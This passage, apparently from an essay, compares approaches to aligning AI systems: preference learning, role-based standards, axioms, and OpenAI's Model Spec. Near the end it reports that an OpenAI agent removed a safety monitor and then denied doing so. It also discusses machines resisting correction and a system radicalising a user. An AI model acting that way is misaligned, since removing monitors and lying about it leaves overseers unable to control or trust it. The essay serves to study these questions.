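The reader's summary also covers problems that are harder to quantify. For example, an assistant that served only its owner might exploit legal loopholes to get her a rhino horn. Russell agrees that this is a problem, and would have the machine weigh everyone's preferences. If most people want something morally wrong, he thinks following them is still better than letting one programmer impose their own ideals, and he expects the machine's behaviour to improve as people's ideas improve.

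People also want different things at different times. Russell suggests asking which whole life a person would choose if she could watch each possible one as a film. The reader points out that there are far too many possible lives for anyone to imagine, so someone would have to decide how to simplify them. Vinding's doubts are strongest here, because few people can have a settled ranking of entire lives.

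A machine could still make people easier to please even if it optimised their actual preferences and not a stand-in for them, as Russell proposes to prevent this. The system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist was optimising his actual preferences at every step. The designers would still have to decide which of Bob's preferences count.

Asking people about their preferences worked well in a small 2026 test by Tung and colleagues, but the researchers had already chosen which features could matter. An assistant helping someone through an unfamiliar illness would first have to work out what to ask about.

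### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that preferences are the wrong target for any AI system with a broad job. They would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would aim to be a good assistant. There would be many systems serving different ends within agreed limits, rather than one powerful system that satisfies humanity's combined preferences.

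A human travel agent works much like this. She tells her client about any commission, checks before spending a large sum, and would never cancel another guest's booking to get a table. She doesn't need to predict whether her client would approve of the cancellation, because the standards of her job forbid it. Those standards also protect people other than the client, whereas a system that satisfies only its user's preferences would not.

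Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that combining everyone's preferences would not replace such standards, because finding the best combination is computationally intractable and people would have an incentive to misreport what they want. Researchers who train chatbots on ratings also mix up what people like with what they think a chatbot should say. Someone might enjoy a rude joke and still think that a customer-service chatbot shouldn't tell it.

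Standards don't remove the need for prediction, however. A good travel agent also books trips that her client enjoys. The rules of her profession limit the damage from a bad guess, but she still has to predict whether this client would prefer a pool or a sea view.

People must also agree on the standards and on what they mean in particular cases. OpenAI tested something like this in 2025, using its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave. A language model ranked answers by how well they followed the Spec. Members of the public also judged answers, and OpenAI reports that they agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This is encouraging, but the model needed more than the written rules to rank the answers. OpenAI notes that a rule such as generally fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" can lead to different rankings, and that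 the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules.

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) object to any fitting of AI systems to observed preferences before release. Collecting more data about people reduces only the error from random sampling. Other errors remain because some groups are missing from the sample, some people don't respond, and those who do may tend to agree with whatever they read or pick the first option on a list.

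Suppose half of a chatbot's users like short answers, but they are half as likely to leave ratings as the users who like long ones. Only a third of the ratings will then come from people who like short answers. With 100 ratings, a developer would estimate that about 33% of users like short answers, give or take 9 percentage points. With a million ratings, the margin would shrink to about 0.1 points, but the estimate would still be about 33%, when the true figure is 50%.

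Rodemann and colleagues prefer to align systems with explicit principles, or *axioms*. They argue that people are reasonably good at stating principles of rational choice but rather bad at following them. Some developers already do something similar. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its R1 model to reason partly by using rewards based on fixed rules. Rodemann and colleagues still accept adjustments based on observed behaviour after release, because errors that enter during training are hard to separate from the rest of the model.

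Their statistical point is sound, though developers can reduce some of these errors, for example by giving more weight to ratings from the kinds of users who rarely leave them. The proposed alternative, using axioms, can rule out inconsistent sets of preferences but can't supply the preferences themselves. For example, an axiom might require that someone who prefers small bags of chips to large ones, and large bags to none, also prefers small bags to none, but it would not show whether she likes chips.

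Researchers also disagree about whether a rational person has to satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that she doesn't, and that she may be unable to rank some pairs of options, which one of the axioms forbids. Two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students refused to change their contradictory answers even after seeing what those answers could cost them. A system built on the usual axioms would correct the students' answers instead of respecting their choices.

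### A prediction is not a decision

When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it kept predictions about people but limited what its models may do with them. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. The new Spec names five values, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what someone prefers.

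*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's warning that a model will fail in cases its users didn't anticipate if it follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval. OpenAI also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email she might regret. The model can point this out and help her think, but it shouldn't act as though she had already changed her mind.

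A model needs less accuracy to warn people than to act for them. Suppose it is right only half the time when it predicts that someone will regret sending an email. If it warns the sender each time, half of the warnings waste a few seconds and the rest may prevent a quarrel. If it blocked the emails instead, it would wrongly block half of them. A warning can still influence the decision, though, especially when a person is working out what she wants as she goes along, so its wording matters.

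OpenAI also limits what a model may infer from its predictions. The model should normally approach questions objectively. Users can ask it to argue for one side, but Newsroom America reports that it shouldn't infer that they want this from what it thinks they would like to hear. Even if a model accurately predicts that a user would enjoy a flattering answer, under the Spec, it should still give an objective one.

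The Spec differs from an assistance game in how it handles control. Russell's machine allows correction as long as it is uncertain enough about what people want. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI requires its models to support oversight, correction and shutdown in any case, so a model would not be allowed to resist even if it were confident about a user's wishes. In principle, this prevents an overconfident machine from resisting correction, but OpenAI still has to train models that comply.

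*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods. A week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This is close to what Dragan feared, because the denial suggests, but doesn't prove, that the agent could predict people's objections.

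Mowshowitz also criticises many of the Spec's new examples for teaching little about difficult cases, because several considerations all favour the same answer. The angry email is fairly easy because a short warning barely inconveniences the user, who can still press send. It is harder to say how often an assistant should question a user who has firmly decided to leave a secure job and has already told it to stop asking, when it predicts that she will regret leaving.
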